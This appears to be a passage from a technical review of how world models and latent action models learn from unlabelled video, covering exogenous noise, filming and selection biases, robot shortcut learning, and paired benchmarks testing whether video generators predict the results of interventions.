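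The proof uses an even simpler system, which we can picture as a wall of lamps. In the first frame, each lamp is on or off at random. A hidden operator controls one lamp and flips it in a third of the videos. Every other lamp flips by itself, also with probability one third. The learner later takes over from the operator and earns a reward if the controlled lamp ends up on.

The videos have the same statistics whichever lamp the operator controls. With 20 lamps there are 2²⁰ possible patterns, or about a million. An encoder with fewer categories must assign some different patterns to the same category, and may lose the state of the lamp the operator controls. To guarantee that it keeps this information, the encoder needs a separate category for each pattern.

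If the recordings included the operator's choices, two categories would be enough, one for when the controlled lamp is on and one for when it is off. Ten recordings would identify that lamp about 95% of the time, because each of the other lamps would have about a 0.3% chance of matching all ten choices.

Misra and colleagues prove that an encoder with at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) categories can leave the learner more than ε short of the best possible reward, however many videos and trials it has. When ε is 0.01, this limit is about 17 million categories.

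This result depends on the encoder being both compact and frozen. A learner that kept the original frames could flip the switch a few times and see which lamp responded. Footage of a second operator, a simple use of the diversity that Schur recommends, might also help. If he flipped the lamp connected to the switch in two thirds of the videos while the other lamps still flipped in one third, the connected lamp would stand out.

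Misra and colleagues also ran experiments in GridWorld, where an agent looks for a key on a 12 × 12 grid, and in two scenarios from the first-person shooter ViZDoom. They added exogenous noise by overlaying ten coloured diamonds that moved along predictable paths.

Agents learned successfully from both forward-modelling and contrastive representations without the diamonds, but the contrastive method failed completely when the diamonds were present. A diamond's path is enough to tell whether two frames belong together, and images reconstructed from the representation showed the diamonds but missed important parts of the game. Forward modelling still worked, though much less well in GridWorld, where larger or more numerous diamonds made it worse. When the diamonds jumped to random places in every frame, adding more of them made little difference.

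A method called ACRO, which trains the encoder to help predict recorded actions, performed best throughout. These results fit the theory, though experiments on a few simple games can't establish that the gap is exponential.

### How latent action models work

Many engineers try to infer the missing actions. A *latent action* is a code inferred from successive video frames that is meant to stand for the unrecorded action between them. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, describe the usual procedure, which builds on a system called LAPO:

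1. An inverse model takes two successive frames and outputs a code.
2. A forward model takes the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame. Engineers train both models together to reduce the prediction error.
3. A bottleneck limits how much the code can hold, for instance by making the inverse model choose from a short list of codes. Otherwise the inverse model might simply copy the later frame into the code.
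4. A policy learns to predict the code from the current frame alone, which amounts to imitating the people in the video.
5. A small decoder, fitted on a few recordings with known actions, translates the codes into real actions.

If actions cause most of the changes between frames, the most useful short code should describe the action, but it may describe the outcome instead. In the television example, a code meaning "somebody pressed the button" would let the forward model predict with 90% accuracy whether the channel changes. Training favours a code meaning "the channel changed" because it would make the prediction perfect.

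Such a code describes outcomes rather than actions. A robot that used it for planning would assume it could choose to change the channel, when it can only press a button that fails one time in ten.

A busy background creates the same problem on a larger scale. Misra and colleagues expect latent actions to work well in simple 3D games, where the player usually causes most of the change on screen. They warn that when exogenous noise accounts for more of the change, the latent actions may capture the noise instead of the player's actions.

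### Codes that describe the background

Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies: a cheetah, a walker, a hopper and a humanoid. They played videos in the background, shook the camera and changed the body's colour. Since they knew the true actions, they could measure how accurately a linear formula recovered them from the codes.

With these distractions, agents trained with LAPO did worse than agents that ignored the unlabelled video and imitated the few recordings with known actions. The researchers then improved the recovery of the true actions eightfold by making several changes to LAPO, such as comparing frames up to ten steps apart and predicting a compact description of the next frame instead of its pixels.

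They also removed the short list of codes and enlarged each code from 128 numbers to 8,192. This goes against the original reason for a bottleneck. If the background explains most of the change, a small code may fill up with background and leave no room for the action. A very large code can hold both, but the policy must then predict much irrelevant detail. The better codes at most doubled the agents' performance, and those agents were still only slightly ahead of agents trained on the labelled recordings alone.

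Using the known actions earlier helped much more. Engineers usually use them only for the decoder at the end, but Nikulin and colleagues also used them while training the inverse model. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, agents reached 44% of the performance of agents trained on a fully labelled dataset, roughly a fourfold improvement. With the labels, the codes could also be smaller. Shrinking them from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16%, compared with 63% without the labels.

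These figures may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tuned the latent action models using the true actions from the full dataset, which nobody has for internet video. The researchers also tested transfer between bodies by training on video of three bodies and taking the labelled recordings from the fourth. The labels again improved the codes, but the agents did no better than agents trained on the labelled recordings alone. Learning from human video requires transfer between bodies that differ at least as much.

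### Why the background gets in

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the training objective. The forward model has to predict the whole next frame, including the background. If the background changes in a way that can't be predicted from the current frame, only the code can supply the missing information.

The proof assumes a simplified model in which all the maps are linear and the change between frames is the sum of an action's effect and exogenous noise. If the noise varies in every direction, every code that minimises the prediction error depends on the next frame's background. More training on the same objective therefore can't remove the background from the codes.

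They also tested LAPA, a full-sized latent action model, by swapping robots between frames. They used recordings of a robot arm and altered versions in which a different robot made the same movements. The inverse model received the current frame with the original robot and the next frame with the other one. The forward model then received the resulting code and the original current frame. If the code had described only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after moving.

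Instead, the prediction looked like the other robot, so the code had carried over that robot's appearance as well as its movement. The prediction's similarity to the original robot's next frame was 7.3 decibels lower than that of ordinary predictions, or about five times the squared error. Its similarity to the other robot's next frame was only 1.9 decibels lower than that of ordinary predictions for that robot, or about one and a half times the squared error.

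### What helps

Lee and colleagues explain why several existing remedies work. One uses an image encoder that responds little to the background. Another takes two versions of the same movement with different backgrounds or viewpoints, infers the code from one, and uses it to predict the next frame in the other, so that only information common to both is useful. A third trains the code to predict something that depends little on the background, such as the recorded action. Optical flow, which measures how each part of the image moves, can also be the target and needs no action labels, but it includes background motion such as a passing car.

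The researchers tried these remedies on the simulated cheetah, with drifting colours and camera positions, and on real recordings from a robot dataset called Bridge V2:

| Training | Cheetah's normalised return (higher is better) | Error in recovering the robot's movement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| With a less sensitive encoder | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| With paired versions | 0.16 | 0.36 |
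| With recorded actions | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| With optical flow | 0.18 | – |

All the remedies helped with the cheetah, but the results varied too much between runs to rank the remedies. On the real robot, recorded actions were clearly best, but the error in the table covers only the movement of the robot's hand through space. Lee and colleagues left out the hand's rotation and the opening and closing of the gripper because none of their models predicted these better than always guessing the average.

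*Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action Conditioned World Models* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar faults in DreamDojo, a system that predicts video of a robot from its actions. DreamDojo first learns from human video with latent actions, and engineers then adapt it to a robot's real commands. In some examples, the predicted robot kept moving when the researchers set every command to zero. Two copies of the same frame should also produce a latent action code near zero, as should a small shift of the camera, but both produced large codes.

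The researchers retrained the latent action model with three additions. They gave more weight to prediction errors on the body and the objects it handles, which they located with a separate image model. They trained the model to give similar manipulations similar codes, even in different scenes, and to give different manipulations dissimilar codes. They also tied the code for two identical frames to a fixed reference point, while keeping the codes for real movements varied.

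Wei and colleagues report that their changes reduced errors in following latent actions by 42% in a world model with 2 billion parameters and by 26% in one with 14 billion. After the models were adapted to a robot's commands, errors were 35% and 30% lower, respectively, than without the changes. The larger model also matched DreamDojo with less than a twelfth as many rounds of adaptation.

The method relies on the researchers' assumptions about where actions appear in the picture and which manipulations count as the same, so despite its name, it doesn't identify from video alone which changes the actions caused. These assumptions are sensible for a robot arm at a table, but they could mislead a learner if something outside the marked region mattered, such as a foot on a pedal.

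### Unstaged video

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, games and robot recordings. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) extends the approach to varied real-world video, where the moving people and objects don't share one type of body. The researchers found that continuous codes with limited capacity could capture complex actions that the usual short list of codes could not. Nikulin and colleagues had also found that the short list made results worse, even without distractions.

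The codes could transfer an event from one video to another. For example, the researchers could take the code for a person entering a room and make the model predict someone entering a different scene. But the code describes only the change in the picture, so it does not show whether the person walking in is the agent whose action the learner wants to copy or exogenous noise for an agent already in the room. Without a body common to all the videos, the codes mostly came to describe changes at particular places relative to the camera.

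To use the model for planning, the researchers trained a controller to translate known actions into latent ones. The model then performed about as well on planning tasks as models trained with recorded actions throughout. So unlabelled video can apparently replace much of the labelled data, at least for those tasks, but the controller still needed examples with known actions.

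## How do filming and editing create false causal patterns?

People who make videos decide where to point the camera, when to record and what to keep based on what is happening or what they expect to happen next. The footage therefore contains associations that have nothing to do with how the filmed events cause one another. Recording every action of the people on screen would not remove these associations.

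A camera operator might move the camera because she can tell that something is about to happen, or someone might keep only the footage in which something happened. These two sources of false causal patterns need different remedies.

### The operator who sees it coming

Suppose someone is filming a football match. A shot at goal is imminent in 20% of moments, and the operator zooms in on 80% of those moments and 5% of the others. A goal follows 30% of the imminent shots and nothing else. The causal graph is:

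zoom ← imminent shot → goal

There is no arrow from the zoom to the goal, but a thousand moments of footage would look like this:

| | Moments | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Shot imminent, zoom | 160 | 48 |
| Shot imminent, no zoom | 40 | 12 |
| No shot imminent, zoom | 40 | 0 |
| No shot imminent, no zoom | 760 | 0 |
| **All with a zoom** | 200 | 48 (24%) |
| **All without a zoom** | 800 | 12 (1.5%) |

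Goals are sixteen times as common after a zoom. But if the operator were forced to zoom in at every moment, goals would follow 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, the same rate as if she couldn't zoom at all.

The imminent shot is a confounder, like the danger in the kitchen. The zoom is easier to mistake for a cause because it comes before the goal. But the viewer may be better off here than in the kitchen, since she can often see that a shot is coming. If she compares only moments when a shot is imminent, goals follow 30% of them with or without a zoom. As in the kitchen, this comparison fails if the operator was responding to something off camera, such as crowd noise or a striker running in from outside the frame.

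An editor causes a worse problem because she already knows the result. Suppose she inserts a close-up of the striker's face just before 90% of goals and at 2% of other moments. The goal now influences the close-up, even though the audience sees the close-up first:

goal → close-up

Comparing only moments when a shot is imminent no longer removes the false pattern. Among those moments, goals follow about 95% of the ones with a close-up and 4% of the ones without. In edited film, the editor may have chosen earlier footage because of what happens later.

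### What camera movement gives away

The main direct evidence that networks pick up camera operators' habits is now fairly old. In *Learning and Using the Arrow of Time* (2018), Wei, Lim and colleagues trained a network to judge from optical flow alone whether a video was running forwards or backwards. They used every clip in both directions, so guessing would have been right half the time.

On UCF101, a standard collection of clips of human actions, the network was right 98% of the time. Some of this accuracy came from black borders, which 46% of the clips had. Compression leaves the borders not quite black, and their faint changes look different when the clip runs backwards. When the researchers set the borders to pure black and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 90%.

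They then looked for other cues the network was using. They took the thousand test clips on which it was most confident, sorted them into 20 clusters by the network's internal features, and estimated how the camera moved in each clip. In some clusters the camera consistently tilted down, and in others it zoomed in. Presumably people filming zoom in on what interests them more often than they zoom out, so a clip that zooms out is more likely to be reversed.

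To measure how much this mattered, the researchers used software to cancel the camera's movement in the clips where this was possible. Accuracy on these clips fell from 88% to 75% after stabilisation. The drop is only a rough measure of the network's reliance on camera habits, since stabilising a clip might also disturb some of the real motion in it.

Video compression could have been another giveaway, because common formats store many frames as changes from earlier ones. The researchers collected 16,900 shots that nobody had compressed in this way, then compressed copies of them forwards and backwards with the common H.264 format. They trained the network on each of the three versions and tested it on all three. Accuracy was between 58% and 59% in all nine combinations, so compression made no difference. (These shots had no borders or camera movement to help the network, and came from a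 different collection, which may be why accuracy was so low.)

The network could also learn from physics. In a longer version of the paper, Wei, Lim and colleagues trained it on simulated billiards. Without friction or energy loss in collisions, the game looks equally plausible played forward or backward, and the network was right 50% of the time. With friction it was right 97% of the time, and with energy loss in collisions 95%. So a network can learn both physical regularities and filming habits from the same objective, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which it has learned.

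These experiments show that camera habits leave patterns in the data and that a network will use those patterns. They did not test the network's predictions about interventions, so we can only infer that an agent trained on such footage would act on the patterns.

A camera's path can reveal which activity is being filmed. In *Seeing without Pixels*, Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025) trained a small network using only the camera's position and direction over time. Given camera paths from first-person video of eight activities, it identified basketball and bouldering more than 90% of the time, but it confused cooking, bike repair and health procedures, in which the head moves less.

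A first-person camera is worn on the head of the person acting, so its movement is largely a consequence of the action. In third-person video, the camera's movement reflects what the operator is paying attention to, as in the football example. Xue and colleagues report that these third-person camera paths are informative too.

### Generators that move the camera unprompted

If video generators learn camera habits from their training footage, they might reproduce them. *DreamTour* (Sastry, Karumuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving five models the same 24 synthetic pictures of interiors, streets, buildings and landscapes. Each model turned each picture into a clip of about five seconds. The researchers scaled the clips to a width of 512 pixels and measured how far the view moved sideways.

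| Model | Sideways travel with no camera instruction | Clips that stayed still when asked to |
|---|---|---|
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 30.5 pixels | 58% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 12.6 pixels | 46% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.7 pixels | 100% |
| SANA-WM | 1.1 pixels | 100% |
| Lyra 2.0 | 0.1 pixels | 100% |

SANA-Video usually drifted left, by about the same distance on average whether the instruction was to move left or right.

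A camera might drift because of something in the picture, such as an open road on one side. The researchers tested this by mirroring the pictures, which should reverse the drift if the content determines its direction. SANA-Video's drift reversed in only 4% of cases, which suggests a directional bias built into the model. CogVideoX's reversed in 46%, so the picture seems to have mattered more. Its camera also tended to move away from whichever side of the scene was nearer, and to move forward more when the centre of the picture was open.

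An operator might well move that way too. But Sastry and colleagues did not trace the drift to the training footage, and it could also come from how engineers trained the models or from the settings used to run them. The drift is also far from universal. Wan 2.2, SANA-WM and Lyra 2.0 showed hardly any, and the last two are world models that take the camera's path as an input.

A robot that planned with a drifting model might predict that its view would slide left while it stood still. This harm is also inferred, because the researchers tested the videos, not a robot that relied on them.

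### Keeping only the interesting clips

Now suppose that people have cameras pointed at their icy front steps. A dog appears in 20% of the clips and somebody slips in 10%, and the two are independent. The owners post a clip only if it shows a dog, a slip or both:

dog → posting ← slip

| | Clips filmed | Clips posted |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and slip | 20 | 20 |
| Dog, no slip | 180 | 180 |
| Slip, no dog | 80 | 80 |
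| Neither | 720 | 0 |

Somebody slips in 10% of the posted clips with a dog and in all of the posted clips without one. Dogs therefore seem to prevent slips, and a viewer might buy one to avoid slipping. But P(slip | do(dog)) and P(slip | do(no dog)) are both 10%.

This is *selection bias*, a false association that arises when the variables being compared affect which cases are recorded. Nothing causes both the dogs and the slips, so there is no confounder to adjust for. The association exists only among the posted clips, because a posted clip without a dog must have been posted for the slip.

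A viewer who knew how people chose the clips could sometimes correct for the selection. Suppose the owners also post one in twenty of the dull clips, chosen at random. The posted clips without a dog now include 80 with slips and 36 without, a slip rate of 69%. Counting each dull clip twenty times would bring the rate down to the correct 10%. Under the original rule, the owners post no dull clips, so the viewer would have to find out how many they had thrown away.

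Selection can also hide a real effect. Suppose turning a pancake with a spatula works 90% of the time and tossing it works 30% of the time, but cooks post only their successes. In the videos, both methods will appear to work every time. This might be a serious problem for a robot learning from instructional videos, since the people who make them have good reason to leave out the failures.

Researchers also select which scenes to study. In *Where to look at the movies*, Bruckert, Christie and Le Meur (2021) recorded viewers' eye movements during 20 film clips. They wanted memorable scenes, so they used ones that people had uploaded to YouTube. This was sensible for studying how viewers watch films, but anyone who used the same clips to estimate how often an argument leads to a gunfight would probably get far too high a number.

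The arithmetic of the dogs and slips is certain, but we can't be sure how large such distortions are in real video collections. Measuring them would require the footage that people didn't post, which is usually unavailable.

### Cuts and the order of shots

Film-makers use camera movement, framing and cuts to guide the audience's attention, and Bruckert and colleagues found strong links between these choices and where people looked. One of their clips is the three-way standoff in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, in which the cuts come faster and the shots get closer as the tension rises. A learner could use the pace of the cuts to predict that somebody is about to shoot, but speeding up the cuts wouldn't cause the characters to shoot.

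Cuts also break the connection between successive frames. Within one shot, the difference between two frames reflects something that happened in the scene or to the camera. Across a cut, the next frame may show another place, or the same moment from another angle. A latent action model with no information about the cut would have to encode this change as if someone's action had caused it.

A few researchers have studied whether the order of shots is predictable. *The Anatomy of Video Editing* (2022) describes a test in which a network receives three consecutive shots from a film scene, shuffled, and has to pick the right one of the six possible orders. According to the paper, this is harder than ordering pieces of a single recording because neighbouring shots often come from different camera positions and have little in common.

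*Shot Sequence Ordering for Video Editing* (2025) reports scores of about 35 for film scenes and 51 for ActivityNet, a collection of videos of everyday activities. If these are the percentages of sequences put in exactly the right order, both are well above the 17% expected from guessing. So shot order contains information, even if most of it is hard to extract from film scenes.

These scores don't show whether a network has learned editing conventions or the order of real events. A network might put a view of a house before a view of its kitchen because directors often begin with the house, but that pattern wouldn't help a robot in a kitchen. It might also put a whole egg before a broken one because a broken egg can't become whole again, and a robot could use that.

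Edited events can mislead people too. *How does it end?* reports that viewers who saw how a larger event ended can falsely remember seeing its missing parts, and warns that trailers and highlights of games could have this effect. *Filling the gap despite full attention* attributes this to viewers quickly inferring the missing part from what they see next. That inference requires some knowledge of how events usually unfold. People can learn this outside edited video, but a model trained only on edited video would have to learn it from footage with the same gaps.

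### Guessing the action from the background

The choice of place creates another association. Someone who wants to play basketball goes to a basketball court, so the plan determines both the background and the movements:

background ← plan → movements

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how well a learner can guess an action from the place alone. They trained a linear classifier to name the action in UCF101 clips, using fixed features from an existing network trained to recognise types of places. The classifier was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

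In ordinary footage, the background is good evidence of what people are doing. Swimming, for example, requires water. The background misleads when somebody does something unusual for the place, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court.

Researchers can find out which cue a model relies on by intervening on the background. They cut the person out of one video and paste them into the scene from another, so the movements belong to one action and the background to a different one. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used such videos to test CLIP and SigLIP2, two widely used models that match images with text. The models had to choose among 400 actions.

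| Model | Named the person's action | Named the background's action |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.32% | 15.07% |
| SigLIP2 | 4.06% | 20.01% |

Both models usually named neither the action being performed nor the one associated with the background, though they saw only the middle frame of each video, which may not be enough to recognise a movement. When they did name one of the two, it was much more often the background's. The size of the effect depended on the place. CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89% of the videos with a background from a weather forecast, but it never answered ballet or clarinet playing when the background came from videos of those activities, which could be filmed almost anywhere.

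Zhou and colleagues also tested InternVL3, a family of models that can answer questions about several frames. With five answers to choose from, the 78-billion-parameter version picked the person's action 46% of the time and the action that matched the background 48% of the time. Giving the models more frames reduced these background errors. Larger models were better at recognizing the person's action but made no fewer background errors.

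One remedy is to remove the background. For a video classifier, another type of model, this reduced background errors from 23% to 2%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary videos from 50% to 23%. A second remedy is to add training videos that combine people with unrelated backgrounds. For a version of the classifier that received both the full picture and the cut-out person, this reduced background errors from 20% to 8% and accuracy on ordinary videos from 52% to 40%. As with the randomly coloured digits described earlier, breaking the association in the training data made the models rely on it less, but here it also removed a cue that is useful in ordinary footage.

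Simulation allows even finer interventions. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, rendered identical movements with different skin colours. In one example, a model's prediction changed from cartwheeling to capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the person's skin was darker. The researchers held the camera and background fixed in these comparisons because their first tests showed that both affected the predictions.

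All these models only named actions, so the experiments measured recognition errors. These errors could affect an agent that learns from internet video if engineers used such a model to fill in the missing action labels. The model might label the person with the ice cream as a basketball player, and the agent would then associate whatever happened next with the wrong action.

### Robots that follow the viewpoint

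False patterns created by filming can make a robot do the wrong task, though the evidence here comes from laboratory recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, finetuned a robot policy called π0 on recordings of two tasks, each always filmed from its own viewpoint. When they placed the camera at the first task's viewpoint and gave the instruction for the second task, the robot carried out the first. It had learned to go by the viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

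They found similar behaviour in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of many separate robot datasets. When told in simulation to put a spoon on a towel, all three policies tried to pick up a Coke can instead. The spoon and Coke can tasks came from different datasets, each with its own surroundings.

The association arose because different laboratories recorded different tasks with different cameras, not because an operator was anticipating anything. But the learner faces the same problem as with the zoom, since a feature of the filming is associated with the task without being a reason to do it.

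Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong such an association will be. Suppose a collection consists of two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, and that viewpoint and task are independent within each. The association, measured as normalised mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, measured in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the association is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and the association falls to 1/3.

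More varied viewpoints alone can't eliminate the correlation between viewpoint and task. Even with four viewpoints per dataset, each viewpoint still identifies the dataset a recording came from, which rules out half the tasks. The correlation would disappear if both datasets used the same viewpoints equally often. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues more generally that more robot data reduces such shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

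### What the repairs leave behind

Stabilising a video removes much of the camera's movement, but it doesn't work for every video. Wei, Lim and colleagues started with about 1.7 million videos from Flickr and had 147,000 left after removing borders and stabilising. From Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions, they kept 58,000 out of 266,000. The remaining videos are unlikely to be a random sample, because a chase filmed by someone running is harder to stabilise than a chess game. Correcting for operators' habits can therefore introduce a new selection bias. Stabilising also doesn't correct for where the operator first pointed the camera or when she started recording.

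A fixed camera prevents the operator from reacting at all. Xue and colleagues excluded the fixed cameras in one of their datasets because a camera that never moves has no path to learn from, but that lack of movement is an advantage for anyone who wants to keep the operator's expectations out of the data. If the camera also runs continuously and nobody discards any footage, the dogs and slips are no longer a problem either. Most fixed cameras don't meet that condition, since somebody still decides when to switch them on and which recordings to keep. A fixed camera also doesn't change the background, so the basketball players will still appear on a court.

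Filming from several viewpoints helps if every kind of event appears from every viewpoint, as in the robot example. Xing and colleagues also found that altering existing recordings to make them more varied within each dataset and more alike across datasets reduced the shortcuts, both in simulation and on a real robot. But several views of the same event don't correct for selection in which events get posted. If the owners of the icy steps each had three cameras and posted all three views of every dog and every slip, the videos would still make dogs seem to prevent slips.

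None of these repairs changes why the people on screen act. Even if three fixed cameras filmed every evening in the cook's kitchen without a cut, she would still stir mainly when the sauce was about to burn.

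## Do models trained on video predict the results of interventions?

Video generators can now turn a photograph into a convincing film, and some engineers hope to use them as simulators in which a robot could test actions before taking them. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passively predicting what comes next from predicting what an action would lead to. It also distinguishes a clip that looks plausible from a model whose underlying world is consistent.

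Suppose a model takes a photograph from a car's dashboard and produces the same clip of the car braking smoothly to a halt for both "brake gently" and "brake hard". Each clip may look fine by itself, but a planner choosing how hard to brake needs to know the difference between the two stopping distances, and the model predicts no difference.

A paired test checks this difference directly. The researchers fix the starting frame, change one factor, and score how the two resulting clips differ. They usually choose outcomes that physics almost determines. The cook's sauce, by contrast, can burn even when it is stirred and may survive if it isn't, so a single pair of clips would not establish the effect of stirring.

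### Two prompts, one starting frame

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, wrote 319 pairs of prompts to go with starting frames from real recordings. The frames come from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and each shows the moment just before an action begins. The two prompts in a pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical variable, and neither reveals the result. In one pair, a van is driving alongside the camera car at the same speed, and the camera car accelerates in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. The model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

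Two experts watched 1,000 recordings to choose the variables, which they grouped into six types:

| Variable | Example of a pair | Pairs with the right difference in outcome (average of nine models) |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Gentle or hard braking | 40.4% |
| Spatial alignment | Gripper closes on the object or beside it | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | Wooden block or sponge | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | Clear road or a cone ahead | 15.5% |
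| Timing | Gripper closes after or before reaching the object | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | Dry road or ice | 14.2% |

The researchers score each pair on four things: the outcome, whether the clips show two different actions, whether they start alike and then diverge as physics requires, and whether the background stays the same. The paired score is the average of the four pass rates. A single-clip score covers action, physics and background in each clip separately.

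| Model | Single-clip score | Paired score | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 (open) | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 (open) | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
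| CogVideoX 1.5 (open) | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

No model exceeded 52% on the paired score, and the four open-source models averaged 28%. These figures overstate the weaker models' ability, because a model that produced the same clip twice would fail on action, physics and outcome but still get 25% for matching backgrounds. HunyuanVideo scored exactly 25% this way on 30 pairs about overtaking. The physics was plausible in every clip and the backgrounds always matched, but no pair showed the right difference. The outcome score is more informative, and the open-source models averaged 13% on it.

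In one failed pair, the model drew the snow on an icy road correctly, but the car stopped in the same distance as on a dry one. In another, a gripper that closed in mid-air still picked up the marker below it. A single model's results could also vary widely between similar tasks. Grok Imagine got the outcome right for all 14 pairs that compared gentle with hard acceleration, but for none of the 18 that compared constant speed with braking.

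Cai and colleagues suggest that models do best when the change produces a large, familiar movement, and worst when the deciding factor is hard to see. Models did worst on the mass of an object, one of the 18 subtypes, where they got 7.4% of outcomes right. But visibility can't fully explain the results, since the researchers edited some of the starting frames to show conditions such as snow.

### How far to trust the scores

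The judge was another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the car stops sooner in the second clip. In a comparison with people on 421 samples, it agreed with the human labels on 82% of decisions, while people agreed with each other on 84%. So it was about as reliable as a second person, but the gap of less than one point between Grok Imagine and Veo 3.1 is still too small to mean much.

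Each model also made only one clip per prompt. Two clips from the same prompt can differ by chance, so some pairs may have passed by luck. Running each prompt twice would have shown how often this happens.

The paper's main warning is that clips can be flawless individually and still show the wrong effect of an intervention, but this was uncommon. Of 2,871 results, 314 had two clips that passed every single-clip check, and the outcome was wrong in about 26 of those (8.3%). The judge found more than 2,000 other wrong outcomes, and in all of them at least one clip had a fault of its own, such as leaving out the requested action. Realism alone is still weak evidence of a correct outcome, because a clip can look realistic while showing the wrong action. But checking both realism and whether the clips followed the prompt would have caught nearly all the failures in this test.

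### Changing the picture instead of the prompt

*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and changes the starting frame. For example, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. In one frame its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge, so the cube will stay, and in the other it is 2.9 centimetres past the edge, so the cube will fall. The prompt mentions both possibilities. In a simulator, this change is an exact intervention on the cube's position.

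The test has 300 pairs of frames from 25 tasks, and half of the pairs are simulated. The researchers call the other half real, though 241 of its 300 frames are edited photographs or synthetic stills. They tested 11 video models, including the recent Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, MiniMax-H3 and Cosmos3-Super. Two AI judges decided what each clip showed, without seeing the right answer. A model solved a pair only if both judges saw the correct outcome in both clips, so tossing a coin for each frame would solve 25% of the pairs.

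Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 did best, with 31.3% of the real pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. The other models averaged between 5.7% and 14.3%. Its 300 pairs came out as follows:

| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Simulated pairs | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 8 | 47 |
| Same outcome in both clips | 100 | 86 |
| Both outcomes wrong | 4 | 4 |
| At least one clip unclear | 11 | 2 |
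| Judges disagreed | 27 | 11 |

The model did worse than a coin because it usually drew the same outcome twice, which always gets one frame wrong.

When a model did draw two different outcomes for a real pair, it usually matched them to the correct frames. Across all 11 models, both frames were right in 307 real pairs and both were wrong in 55, so the models were using something relevant in the pictures. Luo and colleagues suspect familiar visual cues, such as a cup that hangs far over an edge. On the simulated pairs, where only the deciding variable changed, the counts were 60 and 42, which is not clearly better than guessing.

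A second test measured whether the models react to the boundary or to any change in the picture. It used four equally spaced positions, two on each side of the boundary, so only the step between the middle two positions changed the true outcome. Every video model changed its answer about as often on the outer steps as on the middle one, with differences between −7 and +7 percentage points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which takes pictures as input and answers in text, changed its answer on 61% of the middle steps and 15% of the outer ones.

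The third test moved the object through 30 positions per scene. The three video models tested were at most 6 percentage points more likely to show the event on one side of the boundary than on the other. For two Gemini models answering in text, the differences were 58 and 62 points.

The judging was imperfect here too. One judge matched human labels on 79% of 600 clips, and requiring both judges to agree lowered the best model's score on real pairs from 34.7% to 31.3%. Neither problem is large enough to explain the results.

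### Drawing an outcome and choosing it

Luo and colleagues then stated the outcome in the prompt, saying either that the box falls or that it stays. With these prompts, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved 73.7% of the pairs. This suggests that it could usually generate the correct outcome when told what it was, but had failed to predict it unaided.

Cai and colleagues tried the same thing with Grok Imagine and got a much smaller improvement, from 45.1% to 52.0% of outcomes. The tasks may explain the difference. "The box falls" describes a simple event, but a model told that the gap between two moving cars should widen must still coordinate both cars and keep the background fixed. The two studies also used different models and scoring rules. Together, they suggest that models make mistakes both in choosing an outcome and in drawing it, and that the proportion of each depends on the task.

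### Playing causes backwards

*YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from clips. The researchers add identical noise to a real video and a reversed copy of it, then measure how well the model removes the noise from each. A larger error means the model treats that version as less likely.

The causal score is based on how often the reversed copy of a video gives the larger error, which guessing would put at 50%. The score is this rate for videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, minus the rate for videos without one, such as a car cruising along a road. If the rates were 70% and 60%, the score would be 10 points. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of cues that reveal the direction of time in any video.

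The researchers tested 13 open-source models on 1,232 videos. Several models did better than guessing and some did worse, but people did better overall than any of the models. HunyuanVideo and the LTX-Video models were good at telling whether a video was playing forwards or backwards but had poor causal scores. Several models had positive causal scores, and the best were in the Wan and CogVideo families. Larger models tended to rank higher, but size made little difference in the Flip Test.

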